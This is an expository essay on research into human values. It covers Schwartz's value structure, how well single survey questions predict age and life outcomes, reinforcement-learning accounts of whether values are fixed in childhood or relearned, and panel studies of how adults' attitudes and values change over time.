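The first test, confirmatory factor analysis, assigns each question to a value in advance and checks whether that assignment can reproduce the correlations between the answers. The nineteen values fitted reasonably well, but only after the researchers dropped nine questions and moved another. They based these changes on the same answers, so new participants would provide a stricter test.

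The second test, multidimensional scaling, plots each question as a point on a map. Two points are close together if people who rate one question highly tend to rate the other highly too. The researchers try to draw a border around each value's questions without including questions for other values. In 12 of the 15 samples, they could do this for at least 17 of the 19 values. They recovered the original ten values in 13 samples and the four broad values in all 15. The order around the circle was mostly as predicted, except that benevolence and universalism swapped places.

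The maps support a coarse description of values because the answers were orderly, when they could have been much less so. Someone who rates tradition highly will probably also rate conformity highly and stimulation lower, so we can predict a good deal about her remaining answers from a few scores. The broadest grouping also appeared most reliably.

But this pattern across people doesn't show how any one person makes decisions. A shard theorist could explain it too. If the same kind of household tends to reward children both for keeping customs and for obeying rules, tradition and conformity will be correlated among adults even if each consists of hundreds of separate habits.

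Researchers also disagree about whether to combine narrower values into broad ones, since the combined values don't always follow the same pattern. Nezlek found that universalism and benevolence, which together make up self-transcendence, relate differently to well-being. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* gives some support for combining them, because both values varied in similar ways across three groups of people with different attitudes to sharing.

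The nineteen values predicted people's opinions slightly better than the ten did. The relevant values among the ten explained 14.3% of the variation in how strongly people believed that it is hard to get ahead without lots of money, and the narrower versions among the nineteen explained 16.5%. The narrower values also showed which part of a value mattered. People who wanted control over resources tended to hold the belief more strongly, but wanting control over people did not improve the prediction.

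### Guessing age from values

In December 2017, *TIME* magazine launched an online quiz that told people which Star Wars characters shared their values. It had twenty questions, two for each of the ten basic values. In *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 80,814 participants aged 18 to 75 to find out how much information is lost when answers are combined into broad values. They tried to predict people's ages from the four broad values, then from the ten basic values, then from the twenty separate answers. If the broad scores had kept all the information about age, the separate answers would have predicted it no better.

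They fitted their equations to four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest.

| Used to predict age | Variation in age explained | Correlation between predicted and actual age in the people held back |
|---|---|---|
| Four broad values | 4.2% | .18 |
| Ten basic values | 9.6% | .28 |
| Twenty single questions | 12.2% | .31 |

Two machine-learning methods did about as well as ordinary regression, so the improvement came from the finer values rather than the statistical method. Even the best equation predicted an individual's age poorly. When the researchers drew two people at random and guessed which was older, they were right about 55% of the time using four values and 61% using twenty questions. For pairs at least 36 years apart, they were right about 81% of the time using the twenty questions.

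Most of the improvement came from going from four values to ten. Scoring one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on self-enhancement lowers a person's predicted age by 1.1 years. But achievement, one of its two parts, lowers the prediction by 2.5 years, while power, the other, raises it by 1.0.

The same thing happens inside some of the ten.

| | First question | Second question | Basic value as a whole |
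|---|---|---|---|
| **Conformity** | Respect: +1.12 years | Behaving properly: −0.39 | +0.73 |
| **Benevolence** | Needs of others: +0.15 years | Helping people: −0.62 | −0.50 |

Suppose a man is one standard deviation above average on respect and one below on behaving properly. His conformity score is average, so it doesn't change his predicted age. Using the two answers separately raises his predicted age by 1.12 + 0.39, or about 1.5 years. The same pattern in the benevolence questions would add about 0.8 years.

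Each of these figures compares people who gave the same answers to the other 18 or 19 questions, which can change the direction of a trend, so the figures don't mean that older people care less about behaving properly. Self-transcendence, for instance, rose slightly with age when Gvirtz and colleagues plotted it on its own, but higher scores predict a lower age once the other three broad values are included. The split in conformity is more convincing because the two questions also followed different paths in the simple plots. The split in benevolence is weaker because the paper's results section reports the small effect for the needs of others as significant (p = .003), but its discussion lists that question among those unrelated to age.

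The quiz may also have exaggerated the weakness of the broad scores. It measured security with one question about being organised and one about stable government, and the answers were barely related. Their average is therefore a poor measure, and separating them was bound to help. But the twenty questions weren't chosen to cover the full range of narrow values, and a survey designed to do that might show a larger gain. The participants were also young, with an average age of 27.5. Because they answered only once, the study can't separate the effects of getting older from differences between generations. That requires surveys that follow the same people over time.

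### Single questions about personality

Personality researchers have found much the same thing. They usually describe people by five broad traits, such as extraversion, which they divide into narrower traits called facets. *The finer details?* (Stewart, Mõttus and colleagues, 2022) used a 60-question personality test taken by 6,126 American adults to predict 53 outcomes, from heart disease to forgiveness. On average, the five traits explained 16.6% of the variation in these outcomes, fifteen facets 18.0%, and the individual questions 20.9%. The individual questions were the best predictors of 51 of the 53 outcomes.

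Some of these outcomes are almost personality traits themselves, which makes them easier to predict. An earlier British study by Seeboth and Mõttus used more concrete outcomes, such as income and body mass index. The percentages were much lower, but single questions still predicted the outcomes better than broad traits did (5.5% versus 4.2%).

A single answer could be mostly noise around a broad trait. To check, researchers remove from each answer whatever the facets can predict and study what is left. Henry, Baker and colleagues did this in *Nuanced HEXACO* (2024), using data from six countries and a test based on six broad traits. They also estimated what the figures would be without measurement error.

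| Median for a single question | Whole answer | Corrected for error | Part the facets can't predict | Corrected for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people's own ratings and those of someone who knows them | .30 | .46 | .10 | .25 |
| Heritability (the share of differences between people that goes with genetic differences) | .30 | .46 | .16 | .39 |
| Stability over two years | .57 | .87 | .39 | .94 |

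So the part specific to a single question is partly stable, partly heritable and partly visible to other people. Mõttus, Kandler and colleagues (2017), in *Personality traits below facets*, had found the same with 240 questions and a group of German twins. Over about five years, the median stability of this part was .34 as measured and .77 after correction. Its heritability was .14 as measured and .52 after correction.

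The corrections change the estimates a lot, and they are sensitive to small differences in the raw correlations. Suppose the unique part of a person's answer correlates .12 with a friend's rating on the same day and .09 with a friend's rating five years later. Mõttus and colleagues would divide .09 by .12 and estimate a stability of .75. If the later correlation had been .12, the estimate would have been 1. Some of their estimates were above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, and they describe the corrected values as essentially an upper limit. The evidence that some stable, question-specific information exists is much stronger than the evidence for how much there is.

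### Lost information and separate causes

The studies of age and of life outcomes both show that broad scores leave out useful information. The claim that people have many small values, each with its own causes and effects, goes further than those findings. Stewart and colleagues lean toward it, arguing that if single questions predict better than broad traits, many specific mechanisms may connect personality with people's lives.

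Their most striking evidence is that removing the broad traits from the questions hardly reduced their predictive power, which fell only from 20.9% to 20.0%. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a set of leftovers can still contain the broad trait. Suppose a trait is the sum of two answers, x and y, which have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5. Removing from each answer what the other predicts leaves

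x − 0.5y and y − 0.5x.

Adding these together gives 0.5(x + y), which is the broad trait again at half the size. Stewart and colleagues removed the broad scores in a similar way, adjusting each question with a score that left that question out. A statistical model given all sixty leftovers can therefore recover much of what they removed. The simple comparison between 16.6% and 20.9% doesn't have this problem, but it only shows that information was lost.

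A single cause can also move several answers in different directions. Becoming a parent, for example, might make people care more about respect and less about what the neighbours consider proper, which would produce both trends within conformity. Two generations might also value the same thing but understand "behaving properly" differently. To show that the two questions reflect separate values, researchers would have to find something that changes the answers to one but not the other, such as a school programme that makes pupils more respectful but no more concerned about propriety.

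Even if all twenty questions did measure separate values, those values would be far broader than shards. One question in the quiz describes someone who thinks it important to be very successful and likes to impress people. It doesn't specify whom or when, so a participant has to average over settings such as her office, her tennis club and her mother's kitchen. A woman who is fiercely competitive only at tennis might choose the same middling answer as a woman who is mildly competitive everywhere.

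Some personality questions name a situation. Mõttus and colleagues give fear of heights as an example of a narrow characteristic that one kind of situation brings out. But Stewart and colleagues advise against questions about specific behaviour in specific situations, such as whether someone enjoys holidays in Las Vegas, because many people have never been there and it isn't clear what the answer measures. That advice is sensible for comparing people, but following it removes the evidence that would show whether values depend on context.

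### A survey that could test context

A better survey would ask about the same value in many situations and ask each person more than once. We could then divide each answer into four parts:

answer = person's average + effect of the situation on everyone + person's own departure in that situation + noise.

Suppose Ann and Ben rate from 0 to 10 how much they would give up to be honest. Ann answers 8 about work and 4 about her family, and Ben answers 4 and 8. An ordinary questionnaire might give them both the average, 6. If they give similar answers a month later, each has a stable pattern that the average hides. If Ann's answers change to 5 and 7, the original difference was probably noise. Asking once isn't enough because people often contradict themselves within two weeks, as Keswani and colleagues found with the kidney patients.

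A fine-grained account predicts that people with the same general priorities will differ, in stable ways, in which situations change their behaviour. Large effects of a situation on everyone wouldn't show that this account is right, because Schwartz could explain them in the same way as Milgram's results.

The survey should also record real choices in which people gave something up, along with who was present and what else they could have done. Researchers could then try to predict each person's choices in new situations in two ways. One forecast would use her ranking of the ten values and how relevant each value is to the new situation. The other would use her past choices in the most similar situations. If the second forecast were clearly more accurate, and kept improving as the researchers added more kinds of situation, a short list of values would be leaving out much of what guides her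 choices.

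## Are values fixed early or relearned throughout life?

A person's past choices help to predict her next ones only if her values haven't changed in between. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (reinforcement learning), Steven Byrnes contrasts two accounts of how values develop. In the early-fixing account, a child learns patterns of thought and behaviour and sticks with them for life. Byrnes prefers the continuous-learning account, in which people keep settling into whatever their innate drives reward in their present surroundings. For example, a girl learns what feels good around her parents, then around her friends, and later in adult society.

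### When a habit stops paying off

Suppose a boy's family laughs at his jokes every evening, and he comes to value making people laugh. At 22 he joins a company where nobody laughs at the weekly meeting. A simple version of the learning rule from the first section is

V ← V + α(r − V),

where V is how rewarding he expects joking to be, r is the reward he actually gets, and α, the learning rate, is the fraction of the error he corrects each time. If V starts at 1 and r is now always 0, then after n meetings V is (1 − α)^n.

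With α = 0.1, V falls to about 0.10 after 22 meetings, so he nearly loses the urge to joke there within five months. With α = 0.001, V is still about 0.98 after 22 meetings and would take some 2,300 meetings, or 44 years, to fall to 0.10. Values can be fixed early only if adults learn at something like the slower rate, at least about the things they value.

When the young man visits his parents, he will probably joke as much as ever, because they still laugh. Byrnes mentions that people can have very different personalities with family and with friends, which he considers possible evidence for continuous learning. This also suggests that the young man has one value of V at dinner with his family and another at the office, so his sister and his colleagues might disagree about whether he has changed.

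### How early lessons could stick

Some early learning lasts. People usually keep the regional accent they acquired as children, and Byrnes thinks this is because the learning rate in one part of the cortex drops towards zero after childhood. Vision has an even stricter limit. If one of an animal's eyes doesn't work during its first months, its brain can never use that eye's signals later. Researchers call such a period a critical window.

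It is less clear that values have critical windows. Byrnes's impression is that the prefrontal cortex, which does much of the brain's planning, keeps a high learning rate throughout life.

In *More Thoughts On Critical Windows*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander suggests that early experiences may have lasting effects because learning slows with age and expectations shape later experience. One of his cousins bit into a cherry tomato as a young child, and it burst in his mouth. He still hates tomatoes in his thirties. Alexander thinks children change their expectations more than adults do in response to new experiences, so one bad experience can leave a child with a very strong expectation. That expectation then colours every later experience of the same thing, and the smaller changes an adult makes can't undo it. Alexander calls this a trapped prior, where a prior is what someone believes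 before new evidence arrives.

An expectation that colours experience doesn't have to be permanent. Suppose a woman is afraid of dogs, with V = −1, and meets a friendly dog that most people would rate +1. If her experience is nine parts expectation and one part dog, it comes to

r = 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8.

This is slightly better than she expected, so her fear shrinks a little. It fades ten times more slowly than it would if she saw the dog as it is.

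For the fear to last, the panic itself has to make the meeting as bad as she expected. Then r is −1, the error is 0, and she learns nothing from the dog's good behaviour. This may be why therapists usually start with photographs of dogs, which cause less panic. Byrnes explains lasting phobias in a similar way. The person keeps learning from the reward signal, but the signal has changed, so more learning doesn't help. He couldn't immediately think of anything besides phobias that gets stuck like this.

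Alexander admits his explanation is incomplete. He nearly drowned at a beach as a child, which sounds much worse than a burst tomato, but he now likes beaches as much as anyone.

### Whether children learn faster than adults

If learning rates fell steeply after childhood, experiments should show it. In a typical experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that give rewards at different rates, and researchers estimate the learning rate, α, from how quickly people's choices change in response to the results.

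Findings on how learning rates change with age conflict. *Expecting the unexpected*, a review of such experiments, reports that some found lower learning rates in adolescents than in adults, while others found that the rates decrease with age. *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* found that rates were high at ages 12 to 14 but down to about the adult level by 15. In *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures*, German participants' learning rates rose with age when the payoffs were stable. The adults' rate was about 0.12 higher than the younger children's, so it was at least 0.12, which is more than a hundred times the rate that would preserve the joking habit for a whole career.

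One reason for the disagreement may be that each person's learning rate varies. Neil, Valton and colleagues (2025) explain in *Navigating a varying reward environment in childhood and adolescence* that a good learner should update quickly when the surroundings are changing and slowly when they are stable. An adult who has lived in the same town for thirty years may learn slowly because little there is new, and might learn faster again after moving.

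Exploration changes more consistently with age. *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* (Giron, Ciranka and colleagues, 2023) analysed the choices of 281 people aged 5 to 55 who searched a grid of 64 tiles for rewards, with only 25 choices per round. Nearby tiles paid similar amounts. The youngest children kept trying new tiles even after finding good ones, while older participants returned more often to tiles that had paid well. The researchers also estimated how far each person generalised from one tile to its neighbours, how much uncertain tiles attracted them, and how random their choices were. All three changed rapidly in childhood and levelled off in adulthood.

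People's way of searching levelled off, but someone with a settled way of searching can still find new things to like, so this result doesn't show that values are fixed early. These experiments also measure how people learn about points over a few minutes, which may be a poor guide to how they learn to care about honesty or their careers.

### What people never try again

Values can also persist in people who learn quickly, because the learning rule changes V only when someone does the thing and experiences the result.

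Suppose a boy mildly enjoys singing, with V = 0.3, until his classmates laugh at him during a school concert, which gives him a reward of −1. With α = 0.5, V falls to −0.35. He sings only when he expects to enjoy it, so he stops. Ten years later he has kinder friends, and one evening of singing with them would give him a reward of 1 and raise V to about 0.33, slightly higher than before the concert. But he never goes, so V is still −0.35 when he is fifty.

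With a slower learning rate (α = 0.1), the concert would have lowered V only to 0.17, and he would have sung again.

Even a perfect learner can fall into this avoidance trap. Meacham and Bergstrom (2015), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, imagine a fox that finds burrows and has to decide whether to dig. Digging up a rabbit has a payoff of 1, and digging up a badger has a payoff of −1. In good surroundings a quarter of the burrows hold badgers, and in bad surroundings three-quarters do. The fox doesn't know which kind it lives in and starts out thinking both are equally likely.

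The best strategy is to keep digging until the fox has met two more badgers than rabbits. The surroundings are then 90% likely to be bad, so the fox stops digging and learns nothing more. After 20 burrows, 11.1% of foxes in good surroundings wrongly think they are probably in bad ones, which is almost exactly the one-in-nine chance, (1/3)², that badgers ever get two ahead in good surroundings. Only 0.2% of foxes in bad surroundings make the opposite mistake, because a fox that is too hopeful keeps digging and soon meets more badgers.

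A more hopeful strategy would help some of the gloomy foxes, but it would harm the other foxes more than it helped these. Meacham and Bergstrom suggest that many people who believe they can't sing or are bad at maths are in the same position as the gloomy foxes, perhaps because of a few failures in childhood.

People can make this error even if they don't avoid an activity completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers people who try an activity twice, then ten more times if the average result was good but only once more if it was bad. If the activity's true average is 0 and its results have a standard deviation of 1, their final estimates will average −0.14, and about 59% of them will underestimate the activity. The bias also appears in learners who update their estimate V after each result r by the rule V ← V + α(r − V). In people who average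 their results, it disappears if they keep trying the activity for long enough. So someone who wrongly believes he dislikes singing may eventually find out that he likes it if he sings at a birthday party once a year, but not if he always leaves before the singing.

Children seem better than adults at escaping such traps. Liquin and Gopnik (2021), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, showed children and adults blocks that were black or white and spotted or striped. Placing three of the four kinds on a machine earned a star, and placing the fourth lost two. Someone who lost stars on a white striped block might avoid all white blocks, and so never discover that white spotted ones earn stars. Only 10% of adults worked out the rule, compared with 70% of children aged four to seven. The researchers had excluded 31 children whose answers contradicted what they had seen,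 which makes the comparison unfair, but children again explored more and learned better in a later experiment without that exclusion.

Like the adults, the children expected to lose stars if they tried a block that resembled the bad one, but they were more willing to try it. When children saw only the evidence that adults typically collect, they drew the same conclusions as the adults.

Six-year-olds will often try something again after a bad experience, so it is less likely that one such experience usually settles a preference for life. But this willingness to explore also suggests that childhood is when people find out what there is to like, and that adults then explore less. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Alison Gopnik describes young rats that approach a signal of an electric shock rather than an uninformative signal, especially when their mother is there. Adult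 rats do the opposite. Parents may therefore influence what children learn to value partly by making it safe for them to explore.

### Parents and a child's rewards

Parents have much less control over the rewards themselves. Byrnes imagines a child who enjoys thinking defiant thoughts and whose parents want obedience. The child's brain can reward each defiant thought as it occurs, perhaps 3,000 times a day (an illustrative figure). The parents can't see these thoughts, so their rewards are less well timed and less accurate. They might praise the child a few times a day, sometimes just after mischief they haven't noticed, and the child may not even like the praise. Such a child learns how to get along with these particular parents, which may mean learning to hide the defiance.

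Byrnes adds an evolutionary argument in his essay *Heritability*. The biologist Robert Trivers pointed out in the 1970s that the interests of parents and children only partly overlap, so evolution is unlikely to have produced children who let their parents mould them completely. Byrnes thinks children choose whom to admire, often slightly older children. This is compatible with his view that approval is a powerful reward, because a mother's approval matters less to a teenager who doesn't admire her.

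One reader replied that parents can influence a child's values without controlling the rewards, because early surroundings affect which ways of living a child tries first. There are far more ways to live than anyone could try. Someone who starts with one could in principle come to live by any other, but the change might take more than a lifetime.

Byrnes accepts that childhood can shape adult choices when the options are unusual. Only about one American in 100,000 lives in the town of Churubusco, Indiana, but a child who grows up there is far more likely than that to live there as an adult. The parents have made living there a familiar possibility, which most Americans never consider, without making the child want it. Byrnes calls this "seeding ideas", and he thinks it also applies to rare hobbies and careers. He argues that it doesn't apply to lying or vanity, because by adulthood people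 have lived for about 200,000 hours and have certainly tried both.

### How often people get stuck

In late 2025, Byrnes debated the importance of childhood with a writer who had argued that people learn habits of thought by trial and error, much as they learn to walk. The writer thought most of this learning happens in childhood, when the approval of parents, teachers and other children determines what works. One example was a boy whose family had emigrated from the Soviet Union. When a friend's mother left the two boys in the car and went into a shop, he burst into tears because he expected shopping to take hours.

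Byrnes objected to the emphasis on childhood, arguing that if something you did throughout childhood is miserable and embarrassing today, and again tomorrow, you probably won't try it a third time. The writer agreed that adults keep learning, since they acquire new skills and get over phobias, but thought that early habits usually survive because people rarely encounter circumstances that would overwrite them.

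The writer gave two reasons for this. First, people choose surroundings that suit their existing habits. Someone who learned early that social rewards are the best kind might go into politics, where such rewards keep coming. Second, people specialise early. A person who learned an instrument as a child can enjoy playing it straight away, whereas an adult beginner faces months of practice before it becomes fun, and may never start.

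The politician's case fits both accounts. His love of attention began in childhood, but it lasts because voters and journalists reward it every week. If α is 0.1 and the rewards stop, he should lose interest within months. His stable values therefore don't show that he has stopped learning. To find out, we would have to see whether he still loves attention after he loses his seat and can't get back into public life.

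By the end, the two agreed about most of the mechanism. Byrnes said people can miss out on something for years because they have never tried it, but he considers this the exception, while the writer thinks it is closer to the rule. Byrnes suggested they might just be thinking of different activities.

How finely we divide values probably explains part of their disagreement. Nearly everyone has tried honesty, so if honesty is a single value, adults have had plenty of chances to discover how much they like it. But few people have told a close friend an unwelcome truth and stayed close for the ten years it might take for the friend to be grateful. If that is a separate value, many people have never had the experience they would need to learn it. The more finely we divide values, the more of them most people will never have tried, just as most people have never tried living in Churubusco.

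### Migration, depression and public opinion

The accounts make different predictions about what happens when an adult's rewards change. The avoidance trap has a separate column because even people who still learn quickly can keep old values if they avoid the experiences that would change them.

| | If learning slows after youth | If learning continues | If people avoid what might change them |
|---|---|---|---|
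| **Moving to another country** | Values depend on age at arrival and change little afterwards | Values move towards what the new country rewards, whatever the age at arrival | Values change mainly where the move forces people to try something new |
| **Depression in adulthood** | Interests from childhood outlast recent ones | Any activity that stops being enjoyable loses its appeal, however old the interest | Lost interests stay lost after recovery until the person tries them again |
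| **A shift in public opinion** | Opinion changes about as fast as new generations replace old ones | The same adults change their minds within a few years | Adults change their minds after contact with something they had avoided |

Migration is a flawed test because most migrants choose to move, and those who choose a country may already share some of its values. They may also settle among people from home, so their rewards hardly change. A fair test would compare people who arrived at different ages but have lived in the new country for the same length of time, and would record whom they spend time with. Even accents sometimes change. The writer who debated Byrnes moved from Australia to the United States at 25, and ten years later few people could guess where the accent came from, though it had never been strong.

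Byrnes uses depression as evidence for continuous learning. Adults who become depressed lose the motivation to do things they have liked since childhood, which shouldn't happen if early values were fixed. But depression might suppress motivation directly, without the person unlearning anything, just as a salty cracker stops being attractive once the body has enough salt. The loss of motivation alone fits both explanations, but suppressed interests should return as soon as the depression lifts, whereas unlearned ones should return gradually, and only after some enjoyable experiences.

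His examples of cultural change vary in strength. Nearly everyone in the United States now has a mobile phone, but a phone is mostly a new way to get things people already wanted. Breastfeeding is a stronger example because it goes back to the earliest mammals, yet most American women stopped within one generation in the mid-twentieth century. This is strong evidence that daughters don't simply absorb their mothers' values, but weaker evidence that adults relearn theirs, because the women who stopped may have formed their views when they were young.

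Attitudes to gay marriage are a better test, because opinion changed so quickly. If people are adults for about sixty years, new adults replace about a sixth of the adult population every decade. Even if everyone who died had opposed gay marriage and everyone who came of age supported it, support would rise by only about 17 percentage points in ten years. Any faster rise means that some adults changed their minds. They needn't have changed their values, since someone who has always cared about fairness might have come to see gay marriage as a question of fairness. Researchers have to question the same people repeatedly over many years to find out how much they changed, and whether they changed most in their late teens and early twenties.

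## What surveys that follow the same adults over years show

According to the impressionable-years hypothesis, people's attitudes change easily in their late teens and early twenties and then become hard to change. Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick formulated it around 1990, and it is still one of the most prominent views of how attitudes develop. It is a version of the view that values are fixed early, though it puts the cutoff fairly late. Other researchers think people become less changeable gradually throughout life, or that they become more changeable again in old age. Testing any of these ideas requires a panel, a survey that asks the same people the same questions several times.

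### A fixed baseline or a lasting change

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how a person's answers vary. Suppose a survey asks a woman every two years whether working mothers can be as close to their children as mothers who stay at home. In the settled-dispositions model, she has a fixed baseline U, and her answer at time t is

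y_t = U + v_t,

where v_t is a temporary influence, such as a film she has just seen or a misread question. By the next interview it has worn off. In the active-updating model, she starts from her previous answer instead:

y_t = y_(t−1) + v_t.

Here the film shifts her answer for good, or at least until something else shifts it again.

Say she answers 2 on a four-point scale in 2006 and 4 in 2008. If her disposition is settled, both answers are equally good clues to her baseline, and the best guess for 2010 is 3. If she is updating, the 2006 answer is out of date and the best guess is 4. Kiley and Vaisey estimate how much weight each earlier answer deserves, across everyone in the panel:

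E(y_3) = α + φβy_2 + (1 − φ)βy_1.

E(y_3) is the expected third answer, and β measures how well the two earlier answers predict it. (Here α is a constant, not the learning rate from the previous section.) The important number is φ, the share of the weight given to the more recent answer. If φ is 0.5, both answers count equally, so people vary around a settled baseline. If φ is 1, the first answer doesn't improve the prediction once we know the second, so changes persist. With α = 0 and β = 1, a φ of 0.6 would predict 3.2 for this woman.

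A settled disposition in this sense needn't be a firm opinion. Someone who answers at random every time also fits the first model, because an unusual answer in one interview doesn't carry over to the next. A low β indicates such cases.

### Four years of American answers

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Each person in its panels between 2006 and 2014 was interviewed three times over four years. Most of the φ estimates were between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 questions showed no evidence of updating.

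One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Its φ was 0.62, higher than for three-quarters of the questions. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all those changes had been temporary or mistakes, about 129 of them should have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. So perhaps 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, had made a lasting change. That figure did not exceed 5% on any question.

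Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the analysis with a method that fits all three answers instead of only predicting the third. They also analysed each panel separately, giving 536 combinations of question and panel. The settled model fitted better in 71% of these, the updating model fitted better in 16%, and the rest were too close to call. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions: owning a gun, going to bars and reading a newspaper. The gun question is a useful check on the method because a gun that someone buys usually stays in the house.

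Answers to questions about gender, civil liberties and trust were the most settled. Some of the exceptions concerned habits that other people help to maintain. For example, someone who starts going to church makes friends there who then expect to see her on Sunday. Half of the combinations about religious activity favoured updating, as did 41% of those about social life. People of every age also made lasting changes in party affiliation, but those over 30 made none in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative.

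The other exceptions concerned things that had themselves changed. Confidence in the executive branch had a φ of 0.95 in the panel where the president changed between the first two interviews. A Republican could lose confidence in the executive branch when Barack Obama became president, without changing any of their values. Answers to all six questions about gay rights also showed lasting change, during years when leading politicians were changing their positions. This confirms that some adults changed their minds, as the speed of change in the polls implied in the previous section.

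The age pattern was less clear than the impressionable-years hypothesis suggests. Of the 108 questions with any sign of updating, only 22 showed a consistent difference by age. People under about 30 updated more on 14 of these, while older people updated more on the other eight. One of those eight was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which few people have reason to think about at twenty.

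### What the test can miss

Kiley and Vaisey also concluded that views on legalising marijuana had changed mainly because new generations replaced old ones, but that can't explain the whole change. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025) report in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* that support rose from roughly 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% in under ten years. By the arithmetic in the previous section, generational replacement could account for at most about 17 of those 25 percentage points. The test can miss such a rise because if everyone shifts the same way, α changes but φ doesn't.

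Random error is a bigger problem. Kiley and Vaisey warn that it pulls φ towards 0.5, and a rough calculation shows how strong the pull can be. Suppose everybody is an active updater. People's true positions start with a variance of 1, lasting changes add q to it between interviews, and error adds s to the variance of each answer. Then

φ = (q + s + qs) / (q + 2s + qs).

Without error, φ is 1, the correct value. With q = 0.1 and s = 0.5, it falls to 0.57, within the range found for most of the questions. But if those small changes continued for forty years, their total variance would be twice the variance people started with, and people's true positions at 25 and 65 would correlate at only 0.58. A φ near 0.5 over four years therefore doesn't rule out a lot of change over a lifetime.

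The second method also has trouble with rare changes. For 58 questions, each model did better in at least one panel, and Vaisey and Kiley note that adding or removing a few respondents can reverse the result.

### How much people change over longer periods

Longer panels are better for detecting slow change. *Change in Personal Culture Over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used 428 measures of attitudes and values from six long-running panels in five countries. People's answers fluctuated a good deal from year to year. They also changed lastingly over people's lives, but these lasting changes were small compared with the stable differences between people.

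Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from asking whether people change instead of how much. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, they used 610 questions from seven surveys to work out what share of the systematic variation in answers comes from people changing. Change was common but didn't account for a large share of this variation. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that change was less common among Americans with a college degree than among those without one.

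Others stress the change in similar evidence. *Adult belief change* (2025), the introduction to a special issue of *Political Psychology*, concludes from the issue's papers that attitudes are less fixed than researchers had thought. The two conclusions are compatible. For example, if everyone in a town becomes slightly more religious, the most devout family is still the most devout.

It is also hard to tell how many people are changing. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey break the average change in a panel into three factors:

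average change = R × S × D,

where R is the share of people who change, S is how far they move, and D is the share of changers moving up minus the share moving down. If all of them move up, half the population moving by 0.4 gives the same average as a tenth of it moving by 2. The researchers ran a million simulations and kept the 911 that best matched the marijuana answers. Some had many people changing a little, and others had a few people changing a lot. Even when they knew exactly how a simulated panel had been generated, they could typically identify only 36 to 61% of the people who had really changed.

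The idea that views are fixed in youth could be true of most adults if a few converts produced the whole rise, but of hardly anyone if nearly everyone's views drifted.

### Schwartz's values from twenty to seventy

Most of these questions ask about opinions and habits. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) studied values more directly, using 19,566 observations of 7,833 West Germans born between 1966 and 1978. The participants' average age was about 21 in 1990 and about 45 in 2016. The survey didn't use Schwartz's questionnaire, so the researchers matched the survey's questions to his four broad values. The table gives the estimated averages on a four-point scale for participants without higher education.

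| Broad value | What the survey asked about | 1990 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-transcendence** | Helping others; being socially and politically active | 2.60 | 2.75 |
| **Openness to change** | Travelling; fulfilling one's potential | 3.00 | 2.57 |
| **Conservation** | A happy partnership; having children | 3.11 | 3.47 |
| **Self-enhancement** | Being able to afford things; success at work | 3.21 | 2.86 |

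The rise in conservation is less impressive given the questions used to measure it. Someone who has become a father will probably rate having children as more important, whatever he thinks about tradition or obedience. A smaller panel of peace-movement supporters answered more direct questions, about social order, politeness and respect for tradition. Their conservation scores also rose, from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale, between the ages of about 28 and 46. But they were highly educated volunteers, and fewer than 200 took part in any two consecutive rounds.

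Smallenbroek and colleagues found that most of the change in the general population came between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties, later than the impressionable years, and that it levelled off in the late forties. However, people can change relative to one another even when the average stays the same. Participants' ratings correlated between .35 and .55 over two years in their early twenties, depending on the value, and between .56 and .72 over four years in their forties. So people's relative positions were least stable when they were young, as the hypothesis predicts, unless the lower correlations only reflect less careful answers from young people.

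*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) covers a wider range of ages. It uses answers that 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 gave between 2008 and 2019. Values again changed fastest in early adulthood, but they kept changing later. Universalism rose relative to people's other values by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, at the same rate at 39 and 59. Stimulation and achievement lost importance among younger adults and then levelled off. Benevolence and conformity became more important to younger adults but less important to older ones.

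The two studies disagree less than they seem to about when change slows. The oldest Germans were 50 at the last interview, so the levelling-off in their late forties may have been only a pause. The German study also followed a single generation, which makes it hard to separate the effects of getting older from those of living through the years after reunification. The Dutch study included many generations but observed each person only about three times on average, so its estimates of change over a lifetime combine data from people born decades apart.

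Both sets of results are consistent with small but lasting change. In the Dutch data, stable differences between people accounted for 41 to 57% of the variation in each value, while differences in how fast people changed accounted for only 1 to 2%.

### Marriage, work and retirement

If adult experience reshapes values, people's values should change most after the biggest changes in their lives. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk 2024) tested this with 40 measures of political views from four long-running panel surveys in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It examined marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement.

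Keskintürk compared people who went through an event with similar people who hadn't, or hadn't yet, because people who marry differ from people who don't, and everyone's opinions may drift over time. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, newlyweds' average answer to a question rises from 0.50 to 0.56, while that of comparable single people rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The estimated effect of marriage is then 0.01, which was also the median size of the effects he found. Only 43 of the 240 estimates were statistically significant, and half of those were no larger than 0.03.

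The main exception was starting work, which moved answers about immigration and opportunities for foreigners by 0.08 to 0.10, usually in a conservative direction, and reduced trust in other people. These effects appeared mostly among people who started work at the usual age or earlier, so the changes may be due more to growing up than to having a job.

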